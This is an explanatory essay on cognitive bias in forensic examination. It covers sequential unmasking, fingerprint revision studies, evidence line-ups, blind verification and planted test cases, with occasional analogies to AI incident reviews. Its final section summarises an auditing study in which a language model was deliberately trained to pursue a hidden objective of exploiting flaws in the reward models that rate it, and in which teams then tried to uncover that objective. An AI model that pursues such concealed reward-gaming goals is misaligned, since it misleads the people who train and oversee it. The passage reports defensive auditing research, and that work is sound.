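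A case manager decides what to test and how, since the right chemical treatment may depend on the stained material. The analyst who interprets the results does not need to know the rest of the case. Krane, Ford and colleagues point out that laboratories already interpret samples without a suspect whenever the police have none and search a DNA database for one.

The analyst does the calculation in step 4 before seeing the suspect's profile because the calculation depends on assumptions about the sample. An analyst who already knows the profile can unknowingly choose assumptions that fit it.

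### A worked example

At each location a laboratory tests, a person has two copies of a short repeating stretch of DNA, one from each parent. Analysts call each variant an allele and number it by how many times the stretch repeats, so a person might be 12,14, or 15,15 if both parents passed on the same allele. The testing machine draws a peak for each allele it detects.

Suppose that a sample from a sexual assault has clear peaks at 12, 14 and 15 and a faint one at 17, and that the analyst concludes two people contributed to it. The 17 could be a real allele or an artefact, a false peak that the testing process produced. The analyst also has to consider dropout, in which a contributor leaves so little DNA that the test misses one of their alleles. Here the analyst judges dropout unlikely and records that. Each contributor could then have any of nine pairs of alleles: the six pairs of different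 alleles from 12, 14, 15 and 17, together with 12,12, 14,14 and 15,15.

The analyst now learns that the victim is 12,14, so the 15 must have come from the other person. If the 17 is real, that person is 15,17. If it is an artefact, the person's second allele must lie under one of the three clear peaks, so that person is 12,15 or 14,15 or 15,15.

To calculate how common these types are, suppose allele 12 makes up 5% of the alleles in the population, allele 14 makes up 15%, alleles 15 and 16 make up 25% each, and allele 17 makes up 20%. The frequency of a type is the product of its two allele frequencies, doubled if the alleles differ, because each could have come from either parent.

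| Possible type of the unknown person | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| 15,17 | 10% |
| 14,15 | 7.5% |
| 15,15 | 6.25% |
| 12,15 | 2.5% |
| Any of the four | 26.25% |

Finally, the analyst learns that the suspect's type is 15,16. It is not on the list, so this location counts against the suspect having contributed.

An analyst who saw the suspect's profile first could easily reach a different result. The suspect's 15 is in the sample and only the missing 16 prevents a match, so the analyst supposes that the 16 was lost to dropout and that the 17 is an artefact. Both happen in poor samples, but the analyst thought of 16 because the suspect has one, and nothing in the sample points to a missing 16 rather than a missing 13 or 18.

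An analyst who allows for dropout must do so for everyone. The unknown person could then be anybody with a 15, which is about 44% of this population. If the analyst instead reports how common the suspect's own type is, the figure will be 12.5%, and the evidence will look three and a half times as strong as it is. Across three such locations, the analyst would report a 1 in 512 chance of a coincidental match, when the correct figure is about 1 in 12. Knowing the suspect's profile has then led the analyst to report a match instead of an exclusion and to overstate the strength of that match.

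The protocol allows an analyst to assume dropout. If the analyst had thought dropout likely before seeing the suspect's profile, the list would have contained everyone with a 15, including the suspect, and the reported share would have been 44%.

Software has since taken over part of this work. Biedermann and Gittelson note in *Commentary on “Strategic choice in linear sequential unmasking”* that laboratories now use programs that calculate probabilities from peak heights, so analysts need not decide whether a peak is a real allele or stutter, a common artefact. They still have to make that decision about other artefacts, such as dye blobs and spikes.

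### How much examiners revise after seeing the suspect's print

The 2008 protocol lets analysts change an initial finding as much as they like, as long as they document the changes. Whether this is a serious loophole depends on how often analysts use it.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison*, measured how 170 fingerprint examiners changed their markings of a crime-scene print after seeing a second print. Each examiner received 22 pairs of prints. In 17 of the pairs, both prints came from the same finger, but the examiners did not know how many matched. The software first displayed only the crime-scene print. The examiners marked the points where ridges ended or split, and coloured the image to show how clear each area was. The software then displayed the second print, let them revise their markings, and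 recorded every change.

| Conclusion | Source of the two prints | Comparisons | Examiner added or removed points | Points added, as a share of those first marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Same finger | 1,695 | 90% | 21% |
| Inconclusive | Same finger | 554 | 56% | 14% |
| Exclusion | Same finger | 130 | 41% | 9% |
| Inconclusive | Different fingers | 150 | 23% | 5% |
| Exclusion | Different fingers | 427 | 28% | 5% |

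Examiners who declared a match had almost always changed their markings of the crime-scene print after seeing the second print. Most of these changes may have had causes other than expectation. Even when examiners did not declare a match, they added more points if the prints really came from the same finger, which suggests that the second print often drew their attention to features they had missed. A panel of examiners reviewed a small sample of the markings and considered most of the changes reasonable. But they also found occasional points that nobody could have detected in the crime-scene print without using the second print as a guide, which is the error the FBI made with Mayfield.

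The changes mattered most in close cases. Examiners declared 140 matches based on eight or fewer corresponding points. In 93 of these, they had added at least one of the points after seeing the second print, and in 85, they had marked fewer than six of the points in the first stage.

The study had one false match. The examiner first marked 17 points, then removed 16, moved the other and added 13 new ones, and rated the comparison easy. None of the ten other examiners who received the same pair declared a match. Ulery and colleagues attribute the error to incautious work. The same examiner kept none of the original points in 16 of 22 comparisons, so the changes in this one may not show that the examiner was reading one print into the other.

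In the Mayfield case, too, the first examiner had reinterpreted five of his original seven points to fit Mayfield's print. But Ulery and colleagues conclude that the amount of revision is a poor predictor of error in a particular comparison. Some examiners made extensive changes before reaching a correct match, and an earlier study by other researchers recorded false matches that involved few changes. Ulery and colleagues think the amount of revision is more useful for finding examiners who revise unusually often.

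### What linear sequential unmasking added

Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, considered documentation too weak a safeguard because it makes a biased change visible without preventing it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking (LSU), keeps the same order of work, but examiners also record their confidence in each judgement before they see the reference material. They can use a number, a phrase or a colour, such as green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable. LSU also limits what examiners may change later, and Dror and colleagues suggest several ways to set that limit.

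- **A cap.** Examiners may make only a certain number of changes, perhaps set as a proportion of the original analysis.
- **Additions only.** Examiners may add to the initial finding but may not remove anything from it.
- **Protection for confident judgements.** Examiners may revise a tentative judgement fairly freely. Before they alter a confident one, a second examiner reviews it blind, or the laboratory forbids the change altogether.

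They wanted a compromise between forbidding all changes, which would leave genuine oversights uncorrected, and allowing any change. They did not say what the limit should be or compare alternatives, but the figures from Ulery and colleagues give some idea of how different limits would work.

For the average correct match, examiners first marked about 17 points, then added 3.5 and removed 1.3, changes equal to 29% of the original points. In the false match, the changes equaled 171%. Capping changes at half the original points would therefore have stopped the false match while allowing the average correct one. The cap would also have stopped correct matches with unusually extensive changes and missed false matches with few changes.

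An additions-only rule would also have stopped the false match, because the examiner removed so many points. It would have helped less in the Mayfield case. It would have kept the FBI examiner from replacing his original points, but the examiners also erred by finding extra features in the Madrid print, which the rule permits.

Protecting confident judgements sounds the most sensible, but it could require many extra reviews. The examiners in the study were supposed to mark an area as clear only if they were certain of every point in it, but they changed points in clear areas in 72% of the comparisons they called matches. If each change required a blind review, a laboratory would need a second examiner for almost three-quarters of its matches. The burden might be lighter in practice, because some of the examiners were new to the software and many were used to marking just enough points to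 show that a print was worth comparing. In a laboratory that used LSU every day, examiners might mark the print more fully at the start.

Dror and colleagues also suggest treating low confidence as an early warning. If an examiner is unsure about much of a print, several examiners could assess it independently and then agree on what it contains before anyone sees the suspect's print. The fingerprint data offer some support for this, because the median rating of several examiners was a better predictor of which points would change than the examiner's own rating.

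Detailed recording may itself affect the result. Examiners sometimes judge a crime-scene print good enough to exclude people but not good enough to identify anyone. When such a print was compared with one from the same finger, examiners declared a match 1.8% of the time in an earlier test by the same team, which did not require markings, and 26% of the time in the test that did. The difference remained among pairs used in both tests, and the researchers suspect that detailed marking caused it. All 103 of these matches were correct, and none of the 179 comparisons between such a print and a different finger ended in a match. The extra work seems to have helped in this test, but it also led examiners to overturn their initial finding that the print could not support an identification. An LSU rule might have prevented them from changing that finding.

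### Confidence labels and the examiner's incentives

Limits that depend on confidence work only if examiners report their confidence honestly. Roger Koppl, who co-wrote the 2008 protocol, argued in a later paper that they may have reasons not to. As Biedermann and Gittelson describe his argument, an examiner considers how likely it is that information revealed later will reverse a judgement, and picks the confidence label with the best expected consequences. So whether confidence labels improve forensic work depends on how the laboratory treats examiners whose judgements are reversed.

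Suppose an examiner gains 2 points for a green judgement that stands and loses 10 for one that is later reversed, while a yellow judgement gains 1 if it stands and loses 1 if it is reversed. Green is the better choice only if the risk of reversal is below 10%. If the laboratory cuts the penalty of 10 to 3, green is better at any risk below 33%. An examiner who sees a 20% risk would therefore choose yellow under the first rule and green under the second, on the same evidence. Under LSU, examiners have another reason to choose yellow, because tentative judgements are easier to revise.

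The forensic scientists Biedermann and Gittelson object to making the label depend on the risk of reversal. In the DNA example, that risk depends on which alleles the suspect has. To estimate it, an examiner would have to guess the suspect's profile, which would bring back the expectation that the method is supposed to keep out.

They also deny that revising a judgement shows the first one was a mistake. They quote the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who compared successive judgements to a watch that correctly shows 6.05 and, four hours later, correctly shows 10.05. Likewise, a judgement can be right given the information the examiner had at the time.

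They would have the laboratory score examiners against the truth instead. The examiner gives the probability that a statement is true, and the penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the right answer, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An examiner who gives an 80% chance that a peak is an artefact receives a penalty of 0.04 if it is one and 0.64 if it is not. If the examiner really is 80% sure, the expected penalty is 0.16. Claiming certainty would raise it to 0.20, and claiming to have no idea (50%) would raise it to 0.25, so the examiner does best by reporting the probability they actually believe.

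This is a good rule for tests, where someone knows the answer. In casework the laboratory rarely learns the correct answer, so it usually cannot calculate the score, and examiners still face the incentives that Koppl describes. A laboratory could reduce the problem by scoring confidence only on test cases and not penalizing examiners for documented revisions in real cases.

Recording an initial finding may also make people reluctant to abandon it, even if nobody will punish them for changing their minds. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* cites an experiment in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict and later a final one. Those who first leaned towards innocence tended to acquit, and those who first leaned towards guilt were more likely to convict. The first verdict may have influenced the second, or people who find a case weak may usually just go on finding it weak. LSU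 is meant to produce some reluctance, but this does harm when the initial finding is wrong.

### Evidence line-ups

Even after recording an initial finding, the examiner usually receives only one print to compare and knows that it is the suspect's. In an evidence line-up, the examiner sees the suspect's print among several similar prints, called fillers, that are known to come from innocent people, and does not know which print is the suspect's. Learning that the suspect has confessed then gives the examiner no reason to prefer one print to another.

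Suppose examiners are given five prints, one of them the suspect's. An examiner who cannot tell them apart and guesses has a 1/5 chance of picking the suspect's. Two examiners who guess independently have a 1/5 × 1/5, or 1/25, chance of both picking it. If examiners are given only the suspect's print, two who lean towards declaring a match could both name the suspect every time.

The figure of 1/25 holds only if the examiners work separately and nothing makes the suspect's print stand out. If it is the only print from a newer scanner, both examiners may choose it for that reason. Keeping the suspect's print from standing out is harder when the suspect was found through a database search. A computer had picked Mayfield's print for its likeness to the one from Madrid, so his print would have stood out among four chosen at random. The fillers would have had to be close non-matches too.

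Fillers also expose mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, because an examiner who matches a filler is certainly wrong. If an innocent suspect's print is no more similar to the crime-scene print than the four fillers are, an examiner who guesses will choose a filler four times as often as the suspect. A laboratory could then use the number of filler matches to estimate how many innocent suspects were wrongly matched.

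Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, tested line-ups in two experiments, the first with 347 university students and the second with 105 forensic science students. Everyone watched a two-and-a-half-minute training video and then judged eight crime-scene prints. Half compared each print with the suspect's alone, and half with a line-up of the suspect's print and three close non-matches, called fillers. Anyone who matched a filler was immediately told of the mistake.

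| | Students, suspect alone | Students, line-up | Forensic students, suspect alone | Forensic students, line-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspect was the source** | | | | |
| Matched the suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Matched a filler | – | 40.8% | – | 35.2% |
| Said nothing matched | 32.3% | 20.7% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| **Suspect was not the source** | | | | |
| Matched the suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
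| Matched a filler | – | 60.1% | – | 53.1% |
| Said nothing matched | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |

The line-up reduced false matches to innocent suspects by about two-thirds, but it did not make participants more cautious. When the suspect was innocent, the share of students who declared any match rose from 36% to 73%, but most of those matches were to fillers. Since half of the suspects were the source, a match to the suspect was correct 65% of the time without a line-up and 74% with one. Among the forensic students, the figures were 69% and 82%.

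Putting the suspect's print in a line-up greatly reduced correct matches and made a "no match" answer much weaker evidence of innocence. When students judged the suspect's print alone, they said "no match" twice as often for innocent suspects as for guilty ones. With a line-up, the ratio was only 1.3.

Participants who used line-ups were more overconfident when they declared a match, and they did not improve over the eight trials, although Rath and colleagues had expected the immediate feedback to reduce overconfidence. A programming error gave the two groups slightly different instructions for rating their confidence, so the confidence comparison is less reliable than the one between match rates.

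The results also show that fillers can give a misleading estimate of hidden errors. If an innocent suspect and each of the three fillers had been equally likely to be wrongly matched, the 60.1% rate of filler matches would have implied that about 20% of innocent suspects were matched. The actual figure was 13.2%, presumably because the fillers' prints resembled the crime-scene prints more closely than the innocent suspects' prints did.

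None of the participants heard a confession or any other story about the case. The experiments therefore measure how fillers affect a comparison but do not test whether they protect it from contextual bias. Miller's hair experiment is more encouraging. His participants had 120 hours of training, and false matches were much rarer with five suspects than with one. But no suspect was the true source, so the experiment could not show how many correct matches would be lost by using the larger group.

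### Whether the method makes experts more accurate

Few studies have measured whether sequential unmasking makes experts more accurate. Most of the published evidence consists of arguments for the method and descriptions of laboratories that have adopted it. Biedermann and Gittelson think controlled experiments are the best way to find out whether LSU's confidence labels improve on the 2008 version.

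Improvements to fingerprint comparison are hard to measure, partly because false matches are so rare. Ulery and colleagues recorded one in 578 comparisons of prints from different fingers. If a new procedure halved that rate, researchers would need more than 25,000 such comparisons under each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The team found similar error rates with and without detailed markings, but a test of that size could have missed even a large benefit. An experiment with difficult prints and misleading case information would need far fewer comparisons, though its error rates would not apply to ordinary work.

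In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) gave fingerprint experts and students varying amounts of case information before they compared fingerprints and shoe prints, and found no effect from withholding it. This is evidence against a large benefit from hiding case information. But the experiment did not test the main purpose of sequential unmasking, which is to have examiners decide what the trace evidence contains before the reference material can influence them.

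In the most direct test of recording a judgement first, Liu and Gao had an AI model do so but let it change its verdict afterwards, and accuracy rose only slightly. The result comes from one model, but it supports the view of Dror and colleagues that an initial finding gives limited protection if the analyst can revise it without restriction.

Laboratory pilots have mostly shown that the method is workable. In 2016 Archer and Wallman described using sequential unmasking in casework on insects found on bodies, which help to date a death. In Costa Rica, the document examiners at the national forensic laboratory ran a pilot that combined training, LSU and blind proficiency tests, and published an account of it in December 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica* (2025), the laboratory regards the pilot as the basis for using these methods more widely. The department had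 supported the project and arranged for the Costa Rican staff to visit American laboratories, so its account is not independent. Because the pilot introduced three measures together, it would be hard to tell which of them had caused any improvement in accuracy.

Glenn Langenburg, a fingerprint examiner who uses LSU, has described cases in which controlling the analyst's information affected the outcome. These cases show that the order of work can matter in practice, but not that controlling the information led to the right answer more often, since in casework nobody knows the answer for certain. *Do observer effects matter?*, the critics' reply to his earlier casework statistics, also disputes what he and two colleagues concluded from those statistics about the importance of sequential unmasking.

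Opinions also differ on the method's cost. Ostrum warned that a remedy adopted too early might do more harm than the original problem. Krane, Ford and colleagues replied that the method cost virtually nothing and that some laboratories already used it. They are probably right about the basic change of order, since an analyst has to study the crime sample at some point anyway. Screening the case file, recording confidence and arranging blind reviews take more time. Langenburg has discussed the costs and benefits for both a large public laboratory and a small private practice. A consultant who works alone and takes calls from lawyers has nobody else to screen the information.

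South Australia's state laboratory, Forensic Science SA, assessed the risk of bias in each of its disciplines to help decide whether such costs were justified. *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science* reports that the assessment helped the laboratory judge its existing safeguards, and that it saw limited benefit in adding more. The laboratory estimated its own risks and did not measure how often its examiners were wrong.

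The method is also harder to apply when there is no obvious place to start. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* reports a survey of 52 legal psychologists, who chose the order in which they would examine three items in an invented case of child sexual abuse. Thirty-five would leave the suspect's statement until last, but 19 of them would read the transcript of the child's interview before watching the recording, and 16 would watch the recording first. Those who preferred to start with the recording called it the original and most accurate evidence, while others feared that the child's visible emotions would sway them. The survey measured only preferences, not which order leads to better judgements.

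Crime scenes present a similar difficulty. Under the expanded version of the method, LSU-E, investigators would form an impression of the scene before hearing anything about the case. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a 2026 review of research, finds it still unclear how they could do this in practice. It recommends that investigators at least keep a systematic record of what they are told before and during the examination.

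## Checking findings with blind second examiners and planted test cases

Sequential unmasking controls what an examiner sees and when, but the examiner can still be wrong. Many laboratories therefore have a second examiner check the conclusion, a step called verification. In blind verification, the second examiner does not know what the first concluded. A laboratory can also learn how often its examiners make mistakes by slipping invented cases with known answers into their ordinary work.

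### What a second opinion is worth

Verification catches a mistake only if the second examiner disagrees with the first. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a 2020 field study by Mattijssen and colleagues, measured how often this happened in real firearms cases, where two examiners assessed how strongly the marks on bullets or cartridge cases supported a conclusion. The second examiner disagreed with the first on 42.3% of the conclusions when working blind, but on only 12.5% when they knew the first examiner's answer.

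Suppose a laboratory's first examiners reach 50 wrong conclusions in a year, and blind second examiners would object to 40 of them. In the field study, disagreement was about 70% lower when second examiners knew the first examiner's conclusion. If the same reduction applied to wrong conclusions, second examiners who were not blind would object to only 12. The laboratory would issue the other 38 with two signatures, and a court could easily mistake the second for independent confirmation.

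The study cannot show whether the reduction applies to wrong conclusions, because nobody knew the right answers. Scurich and Albright (2026) make this point in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, and describe the study as the only empirical one on verification in firearms examination. Some of the extra disagreements must have been mistakes by the second examiner, and others may have been small differences over the strength of the evidence. Scurich and Albright nevertheless call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" to the extent that it gives a false impression of independent agreement. They are right about the false impression, but second examiners who knew the first answer still disagreed one time in eight, so their checks had some value.

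In *Testing for potential contextual bias effects during the verification stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) gave 43 fingerprint experts the same six pairs of prints. Sixteen also received a worksheet and an official report that supposedly contained the conclusions of an internationally recognised examiner. Twelve received a worksheet supposedly from an ordinary trained examiner, and 15 received no conclusions.

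The two groups of experts that saw a colleague's conclusions gave fewer definite answers than the control group, and fewer wrong ones. If they had simply deferred to their colleagues, they should have made more mistakes. The 86 medical students who took the same test were more inclined than the experts to follow a wrong suggestion.

The colleague's conclusions made the experts more cautious, possibly because they suspected a trick when they were shown a famous examiner's worksheet in an experiment. An examiner verifying an ordinary case has no reason to suspect one, so the field study is probably the better guide to practice in working laboratories. But the experiment is good evidence that an expert who knows a colleague's answer will not always repeat it.

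### Blind verification that was not blind

A laboratory can have a policy of blind verification and still fail to carry it out. *Report of Findings* (Nichols, 2024) describes a serious error at the Rhode Island State Crime Laboratory, which had hired Nichols, a firearms consultant, to review its work. In 2021 an examiner concluded that a particular Glock pistol had fired 13 cartridge cases, and a colleague verified the match. The first examiner was later unable to testify, so in 2024 the colleague examined the evidence again, and a third examiner verified the result. All three were wrong, because the cartridge cases came from a different Glock that another agency had recovered.

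The two pistols left such different marks on the base of a cartridge case that Nichols thought the difference alone should have ruled out a match. The examiners had instead concentrated on another mark, where some fine lines happened to correspond.

The laboratory's policy called for blind verification of every conclusion except the simplest exclusions. But its worksheet apparently had room for both examiners' results, so the second could see what the first had written. The third examiner told Nichols that the first had mentioned in conversation that the case was a match. The examiner who repeated the comparison in 2024 had already agreed with the conclusion in 2021. Nichols concluded that nothing in the laboratory's policies had caused the error, which is hard to reconcile with the shared worksheet.

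The examiners also had little reason to reconsider their conclusion. In April 2022 a national database had flagged a possible link between the cartridge cases and the other Glock. Nichols thinks the examiners would have taken this for a false lead, because they believed they had already found the right gun. The FBI had dismissed the Spanish laboratory's doubts about the Mayfield print in much the same way.

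In *Firearm Forensics Is Still Troubled by Systemic Failure*, a Scientific American opinion article about the case, Scurich mentions a prominent firearms examiner who testified in 2023 that in over 50 years he had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first. Examiners may sometimes settle disagreements before anyone records them. But if a laboratory's verification never produces a disagreement, that is a better reason to examine the procedure than to trust the results.

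### Bias cascade and bias snowball

The same information can mislead people at several stages of an investigation. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror calls this a bias cascade. In his example, the police describe a suicide as a homicide. The crime scene investigator hears this first and may fail to collect evidence of suicide. The pathologist then hears the same description before the autopsy. If both support the homicide theory, they seem to have reached it separately, although each got it from the police.

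In a bias snowball, each person who has been influenced also influences the next. Suppose a DNA examiner knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect, and this affects how the examiner interprets a mixed sample. The fingerprint examiner then hears about both the identification and the DNA result. If the eyewitness was mistaken, the mistake can affect the fingerprint comparison twice, directly and through a DNA result that looks like separate scientific evidence.

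Dror explains the danger with the "Swiss cheese" model from accident investigation, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes in different places. An error gets through only if the holes line up. If three safeguards each miss one error in ten, and they fail independently, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same briefing makes all three miss the same errors, the second and third safeguards add nothing, and one error in ten still gets through.

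Dror lists non-blind verification as an example of a cascade. By his definitions it can also be a snowball, since the second examiner may know both the case information and the first examiner's conclusion. A case manager can prevent the police theory from cascading by withholding it from everyone, but preventing a snowball also requires keeping each analyst's conclusion from the others. In an AI incident review, the person reading the training data should not be told the engineers' theory or what a colleague found in the transcripts, unless the task requires it.

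Dror acknowledges that researchers have mostly studied bias one stage at a time. There is evidence that irrelevant information can pass from one stage to another. Dror cites a study in which details from the place where a skeleton was found, such as clothing, affected how forensic anthropologists judged its sex. It is much less clear how much bias accumulates over a whole investigation.

On April 18, 2024, an Oregon circuit court in Multnomah County barred the prosecution in a firearms case from presenting evidence that a second examiner had verified the first one's work. The verification was non-blind, since the verifier had known the first examiner's conclusions before doing their own analysis. The court found "reasons to question the value of the verifier's conclusion."

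A trial court made this decision, so other courts do not have to follow it. In the passage Dror quotes, the court excludes only the verification and does not say whether the first examiner could testify. Under the same rule, an incident report could record that a reviewer who already knew the conclusion had read the finding, but would not count that reviewer as independent support for it.

### Which cases to check blind

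Blind verification takes more work than asking a colleague to look over a result, so a laboratory may not want to do it every time. It could check every case, a random sample, or only the hard cases. To compare these options, suppose a laboratory does 1,000 comparisons a year, 200 of them hard. The first examiners make ten mistakes on the hard comparisons and two on the rest, and blind second examiners catch 80% of the mistakes in the comparisons they check.

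| Cases checked blind | Number of checks | Mistakes caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | 1,000 | 9.6 of 12 |
| A random 20% | 200 | 1.9 of 12 |
| All the hard cases | 200 | 8 of 12 |

Checking hard cases catches four times as many mistakes as checking a random sample of the same size. But someone has to identify the hard cases, and examiners who make a mistake may not notice that the case is hard. The examiner who made the only false match in Ulery and colleagues' study had rated the comparison easy, and the FBI's examiners were "absolutely confident" about Mayfield. If examiners failed to flag half of the hard cases in which they had made a mistake, checking the flagged cases would catch four mistakes instead of eight.

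A laboratory can also reveal the first examiner's conclusion to the second by sending only matches for verification. Choosing cases at random avoids this and lets the laboratory estimate how often its examiners disagree across all their work, but it leaves most individual mistakes uncorrected.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has a smaller programme, in which managers of its firearms section choose one case a month for blind verification (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022, *Blind testing in firearms*). Normally, the second examiner can see the first examiner's conclusion. The programme may help managers notice a problem, but it cannot give a reliable disagreement rate for the whole section because managers pick the cases.

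Scurich and Albright say that researchers still need to find out how effective verification is, so there is no good experimental basis for preferring one of these policies. An AI incident review could reasonably have someone check every main conclusion blind, because there are usually few of them, and check a random sample of the thousands of routine judgements about individual transcripts. Reviewers could also add hard cases, choosing them by a rule, such as all transcripts with missing records, so that the choice does not depend on the first reader's confidence.

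### Settling disagreements

More blind checks mean more disagreements, and bias can return when people try to settle them. In the field study of firearms cases, the odds that an examiner's proposed conclusion became the final one were about 2.5 times higher for examiners of higher status. Senior examiners may be right more often, which would justify some of this difference, but nobody can tell how much without known answers. According to Scurich and Albright, knowing the first examiner's conclusion also influenced the second examiner more when the first had higher status, such as permission to testify in court.

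The Rhode Island laboratory's rule was to report an unresolved disagreement as inconclusive. Nichols objected that this misrepresents both examiners if one sees a match and the other an exclusion, because each believes the evidence is good enough for a definite answer. He suggested either having a third examiner work independently and reporting the majority's conclusion, with the other opinion kept in the notes, or sending the case to an outside consultant.

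In a test case from Houston, one examiner found a comparison of two bullets inconclusive, while a second correctly thought the same gun had fired both. After looking at the bullets together, they settled on inconclusive because the bullets were distorted. A manager later agreed that the damage justified the cautious answer, and it may well have, but a reader who saw only the final conclusion would not have learned that one examiner had seen a match.

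### The planted cases in Houston

A planted case has a known answer, whereas in ordinary casework nobody can be certain which examiner is right. If the planted case looks like real work, it also shows how examiners behave when they do not know they are being tested. The Houston laboratory began planting cases in toxicology in September 2015 and in firearms that December. Its quality division, which is separate from the testing sections, prepares the cases and submits them in the same packaging as evidence from the Houston police.

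To make a firearms test case, the staff fire guns that the police are about to destroy, employees' guns, or guns from the laboratory's collection. When a case involves more than one gun, they mark the bullets and cartridge cases with ultraviolet ink that the examiners cannot see, so the staff can later tell which gun fired each item. By mid-2018 they were aiming to submit one case a month, about 5% of the firearms section's output.

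Between December 2015 and June 2021, the section completed 51 planted cases. The results below are for comparisons where the staff knew whether the same gun had fired both items.

| True answer | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 | 119 | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 | 106 | 0 |

The examiners never declared a false match or a false exclusion, but they recognised only about a quarter of the pairs from different guns as different. Neuman and colleagues do not count an inconclusive answer as an error, though it is much less useful than an exclusion to someone whose gun did not fire the bullet. They deliberately included difficult items, so inconclusive answers may be less common in real cases.

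Two examiners had agreed on each of these conclusions, usually after a verification that was not blind. The results therefore measure the whole procedure, not how often one examiner working alone would make a mistake. This is an advantage for a laboratory that always uses two examiners, because it wants to know how reliable its final reports are.

People outside the laboratory can also plant test cases. In *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues describe a Dutch programme in which the national police made 21 cartridge case tests in 2015 and 2016 and submitted them to the Netherlands Forensic Institute as real cases. The University of Twente supervised the programme. This arrangement makes it harder for a laboratory to test itself leniently, but the police and the university must both keep the tests secret.

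### What a record of no errors can prove

An examiner who makes no mistakes in a test may have been lucky. If the true error rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

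(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no errors in 60 planted cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 error-free cases. At Houston's rate of one planted case a month, a laboratory would need five years to reach the 5% limit and 25 years to reach 1%.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a case. The Houston data allow at least four choices.

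| What is counted | n | Highest plausible error rate (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| All determinations, including whether an item was usable | 570 | 0.5% |
| Comparisons of items from different guns | 143 | 2.1% |
| Whole planted cases | 51 | 5.9% |
| Definite answers about items from different guns | 37 | 8.1% |

The first figure is a misleading measure of how often examiners declare a false match, because a false match is impossible when the same gun fired both items. Only the 143 comparisons of items from different guns could have produced one. These comparisons were also not independent. A single planted case could contain up to 41 items, and the same examiners compared many of them with each other, so one misunderstanding could have caused several mistakes. Counting whole cases avoids this problem, although some of the 51 cases may not have included a second gun.

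The last row leaves out inconclusive answers, so it shows how often examiners are wrong when they reach a definite conclusion about items from different guns. Scurich and Albright object to scoring tests this way because examiners can improve their scores by avoiding the hardest questions. A laboratory could publish both figures and let readers see how much the difference matters.

An organisation that reviews AI incidents would have even fewer test cases. A team that found the right cause in all of ten planted incidents could still have a true failure rate of 26%. The shortcut 3/n gives 30% because it is less accurate for small numbers. Ten planted incidents would be far too few to certify a good team, though they would be enough to expose a very unreliable one.

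### Examiners who recognise the test

Planted cases work only if examiners cannot tell them from real ones. The Houston examiners knew about the programme, and the laboratory gave a gift card to any examiner who spotted a planted case. An examiner who wrongly suspected a real case had to pay the director a dollar. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*, one examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old for a recent case.

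These failures let Scurich and the Houston staff compare examiners who had recognised a test with examiners who had not. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025) reports that examiners who knew they were being tested were 43.5% more likely to call a comparison inconclusive. If that is a relative increase, it would raise an inconclusive rate of 40% to about 57%. The Hawthorne effect is the tendency of people to behave differently when they know they are being studied.

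The finding matters because courts often hear error rates from studies in which every participant knows they are being tested. The usual scoring doesn't count "inconclusive" as an error, so examiners can avoid errors by giving that answer to the hardest questions. Undark reports that examiners in earlier studies called more than half of comparisons inconclusive, compared with about 20% in casework, according to a 2022 survey of examiners. Dror thinks the Houston data show that all such studies done so far are invalid.

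That is too much to conclude from these data. For both bullets and cartridge cases, only three of the 11 examiners recognised tests. Recognition was not randomly assigned, and examiners who are good at spotting tests may also be more cautious. The cases they recognised were presumably the least realistic, and may have been unusual in other ways that made them harder to judge. Peter Stout, who runs the Houston laboratory and worked on the study, told Undark that the results might not apply to the roughly 900 examiners in the United States. Other researchers have disputed the findings, and the journal has opened an investigation into concerns about the paper.

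A commercial test from 2023 suggests that knowing about a test can also make examiners less careful. Collaborative Testing Services, a major supplier of such tests, asked examiners whether a known gun had fired any of four bullets. It had fired none. One bullet was easy to exclude because it came from a different type of gun. For the other three, Scurich and Albright calculate that 19.2% of the answers were false matches, although error rates on the company's firearms tests are usually 1% or less. Nearly half of the answers for these three bullets were inconclusive, and the company marked those as correct.

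When the examiners' professional association looked into the result, it found that some participants had assumed there must be a match somewhere. One participant who declared a false match had a colleague verify it, but the colleague already knew the conclusion and agreed without discussion. People taking a test seem to do what they think is expected of them, which may be to act cautiously in one laboratory and to find a match in another. A planted case avoids both problems as long as nobody recognises it as a test.

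### Blind audits of AI models

AI researchers plant problems too, but mostly in models rather than in investigators' ordinary work. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the automated systems that rate answers during training, even where those systems were known to have flaws. Four teams who didn't know this objective then looked for worrying behaviour in the model. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data all found the objective, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

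Access evidently helped, but one team's failure is weak evidence of how much. That team had neither the weights nor the training data, so we can't tell from its failure which of them mattered more. By the calculation above, three successes out of three are also compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

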